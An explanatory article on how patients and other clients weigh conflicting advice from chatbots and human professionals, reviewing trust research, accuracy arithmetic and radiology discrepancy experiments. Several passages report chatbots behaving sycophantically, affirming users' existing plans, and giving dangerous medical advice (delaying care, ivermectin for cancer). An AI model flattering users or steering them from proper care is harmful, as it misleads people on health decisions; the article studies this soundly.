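# When AI advice contradicts a human professional: how clients decide whom to believe

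## How a client can weigh two advisers who disagree

A client, such as a patient, an investor or a person with a legal problem, can now ask the same question of a professional and a large language model (LLM). The professional is a trained and accountable human, such as a doctor or a lawyer. The LLM is an AI system that is trained on text and writes answers, and most people use one through a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When the answers conflict, the client must choose between them, usually without the training to check either.

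In November 2026 a 37-year-old man from Tel Aviv stopped a CrossFit session because of an odd pain around his shoulder, which spread to his ribs. Over four days an urgent-care centre, a clinic and a hospital emergency department each told him the cause was probably muscular. He was also consulting ChatGPT, which repeatedly suggested a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks a vessel in the lung. The Israeli news site ynet reported that a doctor at a second hospital then widened the investigation and found the clot (הדר, 2026, *הרופא סירב לבדוק את מה שצ'אט GPT הציע*, "The doctor refused to check what ChatGPT suggested").

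A Florida pastor with the same illness, by contrast, says ChatGPT's advice harmed him. According to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him*, his lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that he relied on the chatbot, delayed seeking care as his symptoms worsened, stayed largely immobile on its advice and suffered a life-threatening embolism. If the complaint is accurate, always trusting the chatbot would have helped one man and endangered the other.

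The doctors and the chatbot in the Tel Aviv case also disagreed less than it seems. "Probably muscular" and "rule out a clot" can both be sound, since a clot may be unlikely and still worth testing for. They differed at least as much over what to do next as over what was wrong.

### Why the client cannot simply check

In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) called a layperson's choice between two disagreeing experts the novice/2-expert problem. Scientists can judge one another by comparing each other's claims with their own knowledge, but a novice has no opinions in the field, or too little confidence in them to judge the experts this way.

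Goldman divides an expert's statements into exoteric ones, which an outsider may be able to verify, and esoteric ones, which an outsider cannot. A statement can be esoteric even when it is in plain language. Suppose a doctor says that a pain comes from the muscle because it gets worse under pressure. The patient understands every word and can confirm that pressing hurts, but cannot tell how strongly that counts against a clot. Most of an expert's argument is esoteric in this way, and so is the step from the evidence to the conclusion.

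The New York Times' *Doctors couldn’t help them. They rolled the dice with AI* (2026) points out that checking a chatbot's sources takes scientific literacy, because the reader must judge whether a source is reputable and whether it supports the chatbot's claim. One woman in the report asked ChatGPT for ten possible causes of her chronic pain, rejected many of them and pursued one that led to successful surgery. She was a physical therapist who treated patients with chronic pain, and she doubted that most users could have narrowed the list as she did.

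A layperson can still check some things about an adviser, such as what information the adviser has. Goldman imagines someone with closed eyes listening to a stranger describe passing cars, then looking up to find the stranger blindfolded. The listener doesn't need to know anything about cars to stop believing the descriptions. A client can likewise ask whether the doctor examined them and for how long, and whether the chatbot has their test results or only the three sentences they typed.

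### Weight on advice

Psychologists study how people use advice with the judge-adviser framework. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), which applies it to AI advice, sets out its three stages: a person makes a first judgment, receives advice and then makes a final judgment. When the judgments are numbers, the change between them gives the weight on advice, the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

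$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose an investor expects a share to reach 40, an adviser forecasts 60, and the investor settles on 50. The investor has moved 10 of the 20 units between the two forecasts, so the weight given to the advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the person adopted it fully.

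The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 40, hears 41 and ends at 43 gets a weight of 3. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore drops cases where the advice and the first estimate differ by less than five units, and limits the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. With these adjustments, its forecasting experiment gives a weight of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Other experiments have found larger differences in both directions, with people giving advice less weight because it came from an algorithm (algorithm aversion) or more weight for that reason (algorithm appreciation).

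With two advisers, a person's final estimate can combine both advisers' estimates with the person's own. When participants in the same experiment saw forecasts from two AI systems together, the fitted weights were 0.37 and 0.28 on the two forecasts and 0.35 on the participant's own first forecast. So people do not necessarily choose one adviser over the other. They can settle on a price between two estimates, but a patient deciding whether to have a scan has no middle option. For yes-or-no questions, the corresponding measure is whether the person switches.

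Weight on advice also doesn't measure the quality of the advice. An investor who moves halfway towards a forecast scores 0.5 whether the forecast is excellent or terrible.

### What a disagreement proves

When two advisers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. The client wants to know how likely the AI is to be right.

Suppose, for illustration, that the AI is right 85% of the time and the doctor 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Both are then right in 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of cases. Only the AI is right in 0.85 × 0.20 = 17%, and only the doctor in 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%. They therefore disagree in 29% of cases, and the AI is right in 17 of every 29 disagreements, or about 59%.

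Now keep the same two averages but let the errors overlap, so that both are right in 75% of cases.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 75% |
| Only the AI right | 17% | 10% |
| Only the doctor right | 12% | 5% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 10% |
| They disagree | 29% | 15% |
| AI right when they disagree | 59% | 67% |

The AI's lead stays at five percentage points in both columns, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. What changes is the number of disputes over which that lead spreads. If *d* is the share of cases in dispute, the AI is right in a dispute with probability

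$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.85 - 0.80}{2d}$$

The two averages are consistent with a disagreement rate *d* anywhere from 5% to 35%. At 5%, the doctor makes every mistake the AI makes and some others, so the AI is right whenever they disagree. At 35%, they never err on the same case, and the AI is right in 57% of disagreements. Even a client who knows both accuracy figures exactly therefore cannot tell whether the AI is almost certain to be right in a disagreement or only slightly more likely to be right than the doctor.

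In practice, human and AI errors do seem to overlap, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for people too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. In cases where one person and the AI disagreed, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer was right 71% of the time when the AI was right, but only 47% of the time when the AI was wrong.

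An adviser's average accuracy may also differ from their accuracy on the client's kind of case. Doctors learn to expect common illnesses before rare ones. In *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026), a report by the US public broadcaster NPR, the patient advocate Dave deBronkart says that his doctors are very good with common illnesses but do not know all the rare ones. If that is true of doctors in general, a doctor who is right 80% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time on common complaints and far less often on unusual ones, and the client does not know which kind they have. When the question is not yes-or-no, both advisers may also be wrong, since a symptom such as rib pain has more than two possible causes.

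Even when the probability is correct, the decision also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a clot would be twenty times as bad as having a needless scan, the scan is worth having whenever the chance of a clot exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. A patient could therefore accept that the doctor is probably right about the muscle and still reasonably press for the scan.

### The cues clients use instead

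Clients cannot check the answers themselves, so they rely on signs of who is likely to be right. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence available to a novice: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Credentials are the easiest evidence to interpret. A medical licence means that other doctors have tested the holder and found their training adequate. A chatbot has no licence, and even high examination scores are little evidence that it is right about a particular case. Most clients learn about its track record through anecdotes. Freethink's *Second opinions in the age of ChatGPT* notes that people who got wrong answers probably post about them less often than people who were helped, so readers may come to think that chatbots are always right.

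Agreement among advisers is weaker evidence when they did not reach their views independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers repeat whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add nothing to the guru's own word. The agreement of the three sets of doctors in Tel Aviv would be strong evidence if each had started afresh, but weaker if the later ones relied on the earlier diagnosis. ChatGPT's repeated suggestion over four days was likewise the opinion of one adviser.

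Judging advisers by their reasons is harder than it appears. Goldman says a novice may learn something from watching two experts argue, if one keeps answering the other's points and gets no answer in return. But a doctor and a chatbot rarely argue directly. The client relays their points, and the chatbot can keep replying after the doctor's appointment ends, so it can have the last word simply because it is still available.

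Goldman is even warier of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise. A ready reply may mean that the speaker has already thought the matter through, or only that they are a practised debater. This cue is weaker still for an LLM, which can produce smooth, complete and easy-to-follow answers just as easily on subjects it gets wrong. The New York Times describes chatbot answers as feeling personalised, comprehensive and authoritative even when they are not.

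Older studies of human advisers suggest that confidence sways people in a similar way. *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* reports three experiments in which college students rated two fictional financial advisers, who each gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. When a well-calibrated adviser gives stocks a 70% chance of rising, about 70% of them rise. The other adviser was overconfident and gave more extreme figures. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and the advisers' confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Researchers call this tendency to take confidence as a sign of knowledge the confidence heuristic.

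People do not always take confidence as a sign of expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that people inclined to reflective thinking saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, though this difference disappeared when the situation itself was highly certain. Trusting the more confident adviser makes sense when both are honest and calibrated, because the more confident one is then more often right. It fails when one adviser sounds sure of everything. Adam Rodman, a physician interviewed by Freethink, sees that mismatch between chatbots and doctors. He calls LLMs sycophantic, meaning that they tend to affirm what the user already thinks. Freethink contrasts confident, affirming chatbots with doctors who are sometimes short, cold or distracted.

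Clients also judge advice by how well it fits their own view. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) argues that people who see a recommendation without its reasons can only accept or override it according to how well it matches their prior intuition. Experimental evidence complicates this a little. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how likely each person was to be over 21, before and after an AI recommended "more likely" over or under. People who already held a strong view hardly changed their estimate when the AI confirmed it, and changed it most when the AI contradicted them. This pattern was the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Even a large change may not reverse someone's answer, though, since a person who goes from 10% to 35% would still answer "no".

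A client may also favor the adviser whose option feels safer. For the man in Tel Aviv, that was the chatbot, which recommended the test. But an option that feels safe can be dangerous if it leads the client to neglect something else. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, told NPR about a patient whom an AI advised to try ivermectin, an anti-parasitic drug, for testicular cancer. Wachter said the drug itself would probably have done no harm, but going without proper treatment for a treatable cancer would have.

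### Measuring whether trust is well grounded

A client can over-rely on an adviser by following wrong advice or under-rely by rejecting right advice. Telling people to trust AI more reduces under-reliance but tends to increase over-reliance, and warning them about AI does the reverse. Well-grounded trust instead rises and falls with how likely the adviser is to be right.

A simple way to measure how well people judge AI advice is to look at cases where the AI contradicts their starting view, and subtract the rate at which they follow it when it is wrong from the rate at which they follow it when it is right. Someone who follows the AI equally often in both situations scores zero, whether that is 90% of the time or 10%. Someone who always follows it when it is right and never when it is wrong scores 100 points.

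In the ten datasets of Berger and colleagues, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the disagreements in which it was right and 20% of those in which it was wrong, a difference of 14 points. They mostly kept their first answer either way. The AI disagreed with the person and was right in 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. These rates imply that people ended up with the correct answer in about 52% of disagreements, while following the AI every time would have given them about 62%.

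The same rates can go into the earlier example with independent errors. Take a client who starts from the doctor's answer, which is right 80% of the time, and sometimes switches to the AI's:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.80 + 0.17 \times (\text{rate of following right advice}) - 0.12 \times (\text{rate of following wrong advice})$$

With rates of 34% and 20%, the client is right 83.4% of the time, which is better than always believing the doctor but worse than always believing the AI. A client who cannot tell good advice from bad, and so switches equally often in both situations, can do no better than the AI's 85%. A client who could always tell would reach 97%. Most of the possible gain from having two advisers therefore comes from telling which one is right in each case, and very little comes from a general preference for one of them.

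The 14 points come from people who weighed an AI's answer against their own judgment. Many were laypeople who had no professional's opinion to compare it with, so the figure may not apply to a patient who has just seen a doctor. To measure the effect in such patients, researchers need an experiment in which they know the correct answer and the AI is sometimes wrong. If the AI is always right, they can't distinguish participants who trust it blindly from those who judge its answers well.

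## Experiments on whether people discount or favour algorithmic advice

Psychologists compared trust in people with trust in algorithms long before chatbots existed. Most of the algorithms in the early experiments were simple formulas that turned a few facts or estimates into a number. The formulas did not explain the number or answer questions, so these experiments cannot show how people treat a current LLM. But they did separate influences that are combined in a client's reaction to a chatbot, such as whether the client has seen the adviser make mistakes and whether the question is about the client or a stranger.

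### Losing confidence in an algorithm that errs

Formulas often forecast better than people do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a review of 136 studies of human health and behaviour in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. Many people still prefer the human forecast. Dietvorst and his colleagues suspected that this was because people had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

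In the first of their five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. Their task was to forecast real past applicants' eventual percentile rank among classmates from eight facts about each, such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true result after each, a second saw the model's forecasts and the results, a third made forecasts and also saw the model's and the results, and the last skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their bonus on ten more applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus paid $1 for every forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

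People who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it. The model forecast better than the participants did, but it made visible errors. In the practice rounds of the group that saw both the model's forecasts and their own, the model missed by 23 percentiles on average and the participants missed by 27. Betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on themselves.

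Seeing the model forecast made people less likely to choose it even when its advantage over them was much larger. When the task was to rank US states by their number of airline passengers, participants missed by about eight ranks and the model by about four. The effect also appeared when the human forecaster was a stranger rather than the participant. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both forecasters perform saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison.

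Participants lost less confidence in human forecasts than in the model's after seeing mistakes. In the admissions experiment, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale among participants who had no practice and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model make forecasts. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts averaged 2.70 without practice and 2.47 after they saw their own errors, a drop too small to distinguish from chance.

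People did notice their own errors, though. In the larger of the two airline experiments, participants without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Both expectations fell by about half with experience, to 15 for the model among those who watched it and to 8 for themselves among those who made forecasts. Yet confidence in the model dropped clearly, while people's confidence in themselves hardly changed.

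A possible reason is that participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this may expect a formula to keep repeating an error that a person would learn to avoid. It is unclear how far this applies to an LLM, which may apologise and revise its answer as soon as a client objects. Clients also rarely get feedback as clear as seeing the true result after every forecast. For example, a patient who never learns what caused a pain cannot tell which adviser was wrong.

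### More weight for the same number

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looked like the opposite result. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Half read that it came from an algorithm, and half read that it was the average of earlier participants' guesses. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

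People put more weight on advice labelled as algorithmic, moving further from their first estimate towards the number they were given. They did the same when forecasting the chart positions of songs and when predicting how attractive and funny a stranger would find a possible date.

| Task | Weight when the advice came from "an algorithm" | Weight when it came from other people |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
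| Forecasting song rankings | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The attraction result surprised specialists. Logg and her co-authors asked 119 researchers, mostly from a mailing list on judgment and decision making, to predict it. On average, the researchers expected advice labelled as human to have more influence, by 0.14.

The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm err, and Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants who had seen no errors either preferred the model or were about evenly split. When Logg and colleagues reran the airline task without practice rounds, 88% of participants staked their bonus on the algorithm over another participant's estimate, and 66% did so over their own. People in these experiments were fairly willing to use an algorithm, but less willing when it competed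 with their own judgment, and they lost confidence in it after seeing it make mistakes.

"Appreciation" is also relative to how people treat human advice. In a further test, some participants read that their advice came from one person picked at random from 314, and others that it came from an algorithm that drew on all 314 people's estimates. For the greatest accuracy, participants should have given the single person's estimate a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm's nearly 1. They gave the person's 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they favoured the algorithm but under-relied on it by a wider margin.

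Seventy people who worked in US national security gave little weight to advice from either an algorithm or other people when they forecast political and business events. Lay people who received the algorithm's advice made more accurate forecasts than the professionals who received it, because the lay people relied on it more.

The human advisers in these experiments were strangers with no particular expertise, or at best amateur forecasters. A client's human adviser is usually a doctor or a lawyer, and people who prefer an algorithm to a random member of the public may not prefer it to a professional.

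### Patients who see their own case as unusual

People tend to prefer human advice when the human is a doctor and the question concerns their own body. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. The sign-up rate was 40% when a doctor was to make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer was. Because the students were deciding whether to enrol rather than giving a rating, this is stronger evidence than most findings in this field.

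Their explanation is uniqueness neglect, the worry that an algorithm will overlook what is particular about a patient. Several of their experiments fit this explanation. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more, and the resistance disappeared when the researchers presented the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor who made the decision. The first exception applies to a chatbot, since it responds to the details a client types in, but the last does not apply when the chatbot contradicts the doctor, because it is then competing with the doctor's decision.

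How strong the resistance is depends on what one compares. Three of the experiments asked people to choose between two providers for skin cancer screening, emergency triage or pacemaker surgery, and stated how well each provider performed. Longoni and her co-authors concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it performed better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, interpreted the same numbers differently. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant no preference, average ratings ranged from 4.64 to 5.97 whenever the AI had the better record, so people leaned towards the AI. The original comparison showed that they leaned even further towards a human with the same better record.

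People prefer human advice to algorithmic advice when both sources have equal records, but they can favour the algorithm if its record is better. The effect of accuracy was two to three times as large as the effect of whether the advice came from a person or a computer.

In a newer experiment described by NEJM Clinician, researchers asked 3,000 US adults to imagine that an AI system had diagnosed their rash and to compare two versions of the visit. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) reports that the AI's accuracy again mattered more than any other feature, and that the presence of a clinician raised the likelihood of choosing a visit by 18.4%. Both versions included the AI, so participants did not have to choose between it and a doctor.

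These participants were told how well each provider performs, which clients almost never are. A patient comparing a doctor's diagnosis with a chatbot's reply has to guess how accurate each one is.

### When people favour the AI and when they favour the human

A single experiment covers a few tasks and one way of describing the AI, so meta-analyses pool many experiments. They convert each result to a common scale, usually Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If responses follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.5 means that a randomly chosen response to the favoured adviser is higher than a randomly chosen response to the other about 64% of the time.

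Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose a capability-personalization framework, which predicts that people will favour AI for a task only if they think it is more capable than a human and that the task does not call for treating the person as an individual, and will otherwise favour the human.

The pooled results fit this prediction. People favoured AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans in all other tasks (d = −0.50). By the calculation above, a response to the AI would be more favourable than a response to the human about 58% of the time in the first set of tasks and 36% of the time in the others.

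MIT Sloan, where one of the co-authors works, gives forecasting a product's sales and dating a painting as tasks where people favour AI. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as tasks where people prefer humans. In it, co-author Jackson Lu says that people want "a human doctor who can see them as distinct from other people". This explanation resembles uniqueness neglect but extends it well beyond medicine.

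The framework explains why Logg and Longoni could both be right, since diagnosing one's own stress is more personal than guessing a stranger's weight. It is harder to reconcile with Pezzo and Beckstead's findings. Cancer screening and pacemaker surgery seem personal, so the framework implies that people should favour the human even when the AI is more capable, yet people leaned towards the more accurate AI. An explicit accuracy figure may have made the AI's lead too obvious to ignore, or people may find a scan less personal than a conversation about symptoms. The framework's categories are also somewhat indirect, because coders, not the participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much personal treatment the task required.

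Perceived capability can change quickly, and attitudes to AI seem to have changed. Zehnle and colleagues (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades of experiments on consumers. On average, participants were mildly averse to AI (d = −0.21). This aversion has shrunk over time and is close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgments of the AI's competence. The effects were also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial set-ups may account for part of the aversion in the older literature.

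An average near zero can mean that most people don't care who advises them, or that opposing preferences cancel out. *In Praise of Computation* supports the second explanation. Given a simple choice between a human and an algorithm in varied settings, its participants split about equally. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, while many others did not move. If clients differ this much, the average poorly predicts how any one patient will respond to a chatbot's answer.

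### Rating an adviser and acting on the advice

Most of the pooled studies measured some mixture of what people think of an adviser and what they do with its advice, which can differ. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. A third meta-analysis focuses on this difference. The American Marketing Association's summary of it, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, reports that people generally prefer a human's recommendation when they must decide whether to follow it, but like human and AI content about equally when they only evaluate it. For example, they are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, yet rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

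That preference weakens when a decision feels distant, for instance because it has little to do with the person making it. Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* relays a similar explanation for the older disagreement, which is that Logg's participants judged other people, while many studies that found aversion asked people to decide on their own behalf. This explanation fits Longoni's result that resistance disappeared when the patient was someone else. It is less convincing for the airline task that Dietvorst and Logg both used, because the number of passengers leaving a state was equally remote for everyone.

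For *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, Kirchberger (2026) asked 524 US adults in November 2025 which arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor relying on expertise alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who made the diagnosis and then used AI to confirm it, and 7.8% chose an AI diagnosis that a doctor then reviewed. The respondents came from an online panel and about two-thirds were men, so the exact shares may not hold for the whole country. The survey also recorded only what people said about an imagined diagnosis, when they had no symptoms of their own and no chatbot's answer to consider.

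Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured both ratings and actions in one experiment with a current LLM. Participants entered a real lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others decided without an adviser. Those with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the chat. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including those who served as advisers.

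The LLM's average trustworthiness rating was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, against 4.35 for the human advisers (d = 0.92). The gaps were about as large for how rational the adviser seemed, how convincing the advice was and how good it was. Yet average donations did not differ statistically significantly between people who talked to the LLM (£25.80), those who talked to a person (£28.30) and those who received no advice (£30.40).

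The transcripts suggest that people may have made similar decisions because the LLM and the human advisers gave similar advice, not because they admired the LLM's advice and then ignored it. Among advisers who named an amount, the LLM recommended £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, which should lead to similar decisions even if clients trusted one far more than the other. Most advice also asked for little change. The LLM affirmed what the person was already planning in 87% of conversations and the human advisers did so in 47%. Neither challenged the person's plan outright in more than 3% of conversations.

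When the researchers asked the LLM to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it was sycophantic, and its recommendations moved towards what users were already inclined to do. Participants noticed this to some extent, since they rated the LLM's advice as more aligned with their first opinion. They did not mind, and the more agreeable advisers of both kinds seemed less manipulative to them.

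An effect on behaviour is still possible. The reported averages and test statistic imply that the true difference between LLM and human advice could plausibly lie anywhere from about £8 less to about £3 more. A more sensitive test, which compared final donations after adjusting for people's provisional amounts, also found no clear difference.

The human advisers were lay people recruited through Prolific, not financial advisers or charity experts. They wrote about 65 words per conversation, against 525 for the LLM, and less often shared facts or gave reasons. The d of 0.92 therefore measures how much more people trusted a talkative, well-informed LLM than a lay person who wrote little. The result might have been very different with a trained doctor. Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed they were talking to a human, but the main results were the same among those who did.

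A donation also has no correct amount, so the experiment can show whether advice changes how much people give, but not whether they follow better advice more readily than worse advice.

Maier and colleagues review earlier experiments on money and morals, which had mixed results on whether the source of advice matters. Advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether a human or an AI had written it. In a set of economic games, however, people preferred human advice and were more generous after receiving it. The content of advice may therefore matter more than its source in some decisions and less in others.

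### One adviser at a time

Very few of these experiments give a client conflicting advice from two advisers. In the standard design, each participant hears from one adviser, and researchers compare the group that heard from an algorithm with the group that heard from a person. Maier's participants talked to either an LLM or a human, but not both. Most of Logg's participants saw one number, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a person.

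Some experiments offered both advisers but asked people to pick one before seeing either's recommendation. In another of Logg's experiments, 75% of those given a choice asked for the algorithm's advice on a person's weight, and then saw only that advice. Dietvorst's participants chose one forecaster for all ten remaining applicants at once. Longoni's chose between providers based on their records, without a diagnosis from either. These participants were choosing whom to consult, but a patient whose doctor says the problem is muscular and whose chatbot says it may be a clot has already consulted both and must choose between their answers.

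The design of an experiment appears to affect how much people favour AI. Qin and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI in experiments where each person responded to only one kind of adviser than in those where the same person responded to both. The preference was also stronger in attitudes than in behaviour. A client who gets conflicting advice has to compare both advisers and then act, so the average experiment probably overstates how much that client would favour the AI.

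One also cannot predict the outcome of a conflict from trust in each adviser alone. Suppose someone guesses that a person weighs 150 pounds, an algorithm says 170 and a group of people says 140. With the weights from Logg's first experiment, the algorithm alone would move the guess up to 159 and the group alone would move it down to 147. If the two effects added up, the final guess would be 156. But the disagreement itself might change how the guesser uses the advice. It might persuade the guesser that the question is hard and the first guess was as good as any, make whichever number is closer to that guess look more sensible, or lead the guesser to ignore one adviser altogether.

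## A radiologist and an AI read the same scan differently

By August 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration had listed 950 authorised medical devices that use AI, 723 of them for radiology. A patient can therefore have two conflicting readings of one scan. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher, 2025) tested how people respond when this happens.

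Researchers asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. The scan showed a solid nodule, a small lump, in the left lung. In the reassuring reading, the nodule measured 7 mm and was probably benign, with a 1–2% risk of cancer, and the advice was to repeat the scan in six months. In the worrying reading, it measured 9 mm and looked suspicious, with a 5–15% risk, and the advice was to have further imaging immediately. The researchers varied which reading came from the radiologist and which from the AI. Participants then rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation from 1 to 6 and chose between waiting and immediate imaging.

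| AI's advice | Radiologist's advice | Agreement with the radiologist | Chose the radiologist's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| Wait | Wait | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Wait | Test now | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Test now | Wait | 4.01 | 47.9% |

The radiologist lost support only when advising less testing than the AI. Participants who saw this disagreement also rated the radiologist lower as a provider, at 6.82 out of 10 compared with 7.45 to 7.58 in the other groups, and were less willing to recommend them to family and friends. When the AI agreed with the radiologist, it made no clear difference to any of these scores.

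A patient can choose the test in that situation without distrusting the radiologist. Suppose a patient thinks the radiologist's reading has a 70% chance of being right, and takes the middle of each risk range. The risk of cancer is then 0.7 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 4%, which is more than twice the 1.5% implied by the radiologist's reading alone. A patient could reasonably wait at 1.5% and want the test at 4%. The lower ratings of the radiologist as a provider are harder to justify, because participants had no information about either reader's accuracy and never learned which reading was right.

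The experiment doesn't show whether an AI's reassurance lowers agreement with a radiologist who advises more testing, because it had no group in which a radiologist alone found the 9 mm nodule and advised immediate imaging. Agreement with that radiologist might also have been about 4.6, or it might have been 5.2, in which case the AI's reassurance lowered agreement about as much as its warning did. The only comparison groups heard advice to wait, and many people disliked that advice whoever gave it. Even when the radiologist and the AI both advised waiting, 37% chose immediate imaging.

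People also differ in how much medical care they generally want. Madanay and colleagues asked participants whether they lean towards waiting or acting, and towards doing only what is necessary or everything possible. About 40% were "maximizers", who prefer more intervention, and 19% were "minimizers", who prefer less. Compared with the people in between, maximizers agreed 0.82 points more with a radiologist who advised more testing than the AI, and 0.47 points less with one who advised less. Minimizers agreed 0.43 points less with the radiologist who advised more. The average of 4.63 therefore combines people whose preferences moved their agreement in opposite directions.

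When nobody recommended immediate imaging, these preferences did not clearly affect agreement. Maximizers may have been willing to reject the radiologist's advice only when another adviser, in this case the AI, supported their preference.

Minimizers did not clearly favour the radiologist who advised less testing than the AI. Madanay and colleagues suggest that minimizers may have thought the AI more accurate, or that a cancer warning overrode their usual preference. But the estimated gain of 0.14 points is uncertain enough that the true gain could be as large as the 0.43-point penalty in the opposite case, so there may be no difference to explain. Participants also reported their preferences after reading the scan results, which may have affected their answers.

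### The pull of the more cautious option

Whether people followed the more cautious advice depended partly on who gave it. The two groups with conflicting readings saw the same pair of readings with the advisers swapped. When the radiologist recommended immediate imaging, 64.5% chose it, compared with 52.1% when the AI did. If only caution mattered, the two shares would have been equal.

If only the adviser's identity mattered, those two shares would add up to 100%, because people who trusted the radiologist would choose imaging in one group and waiting in the other, and people who trusted the AI would do the reverse. They add up to about 117%, so people also favored the more cautious option. Across the two groups, 58% chose the more cautious option and 56% chose the radiologist's, so both influences were modest and about equally strong.

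*Who is Trusted for a Second Opinion?* (Detjen, Densky and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects in a breast screening scenario. Its 339 participants received recommendations from a physician and an AI about whether to have a biopsy, the removal of a tissue sample for testing. The table compares their choices with those in the lung experiment.

| Who recommended the test | Chose immediate imaging (lung) | Chose the biopsy (breast) |
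|---|---|---|
| Neither | 37% | 25% |
| Only the AI | 52% | 66% |
| Only the radiologist or physician | 64.5% | 97% |
| Both | Not tested | 99% |

Detjen and colleagues describe the 97% as the share who followed the physician when the physician and the AI disagreed. It presumably covers only cases where the physician recommended the biopsy, since two-thirds sided with the AI when only the AI recommended it. If so, in both experiments, a recommendation from the physician alone raised the share choosing the test nearly twice as much as one from the AI alone.

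The breast experiment also partly covers the group missing from the lung experiment. When the physician recommended a biopsy, 99% chose it if the AI agreed and 97% if the AI disagreed, so the AI's reassurance hardly mattered. However, almost everyone chose the biopsy, which left little room for a difference to appear. Reassurance might matter more when the physician's recommendation is less compelling.

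Participants generally trusted physicians more than the AI, yet most followed the AI when only the AI recommended a biopsy. Detjen and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. A person who follows the AI's advice therefore does not necessarily trust it more than the physician.

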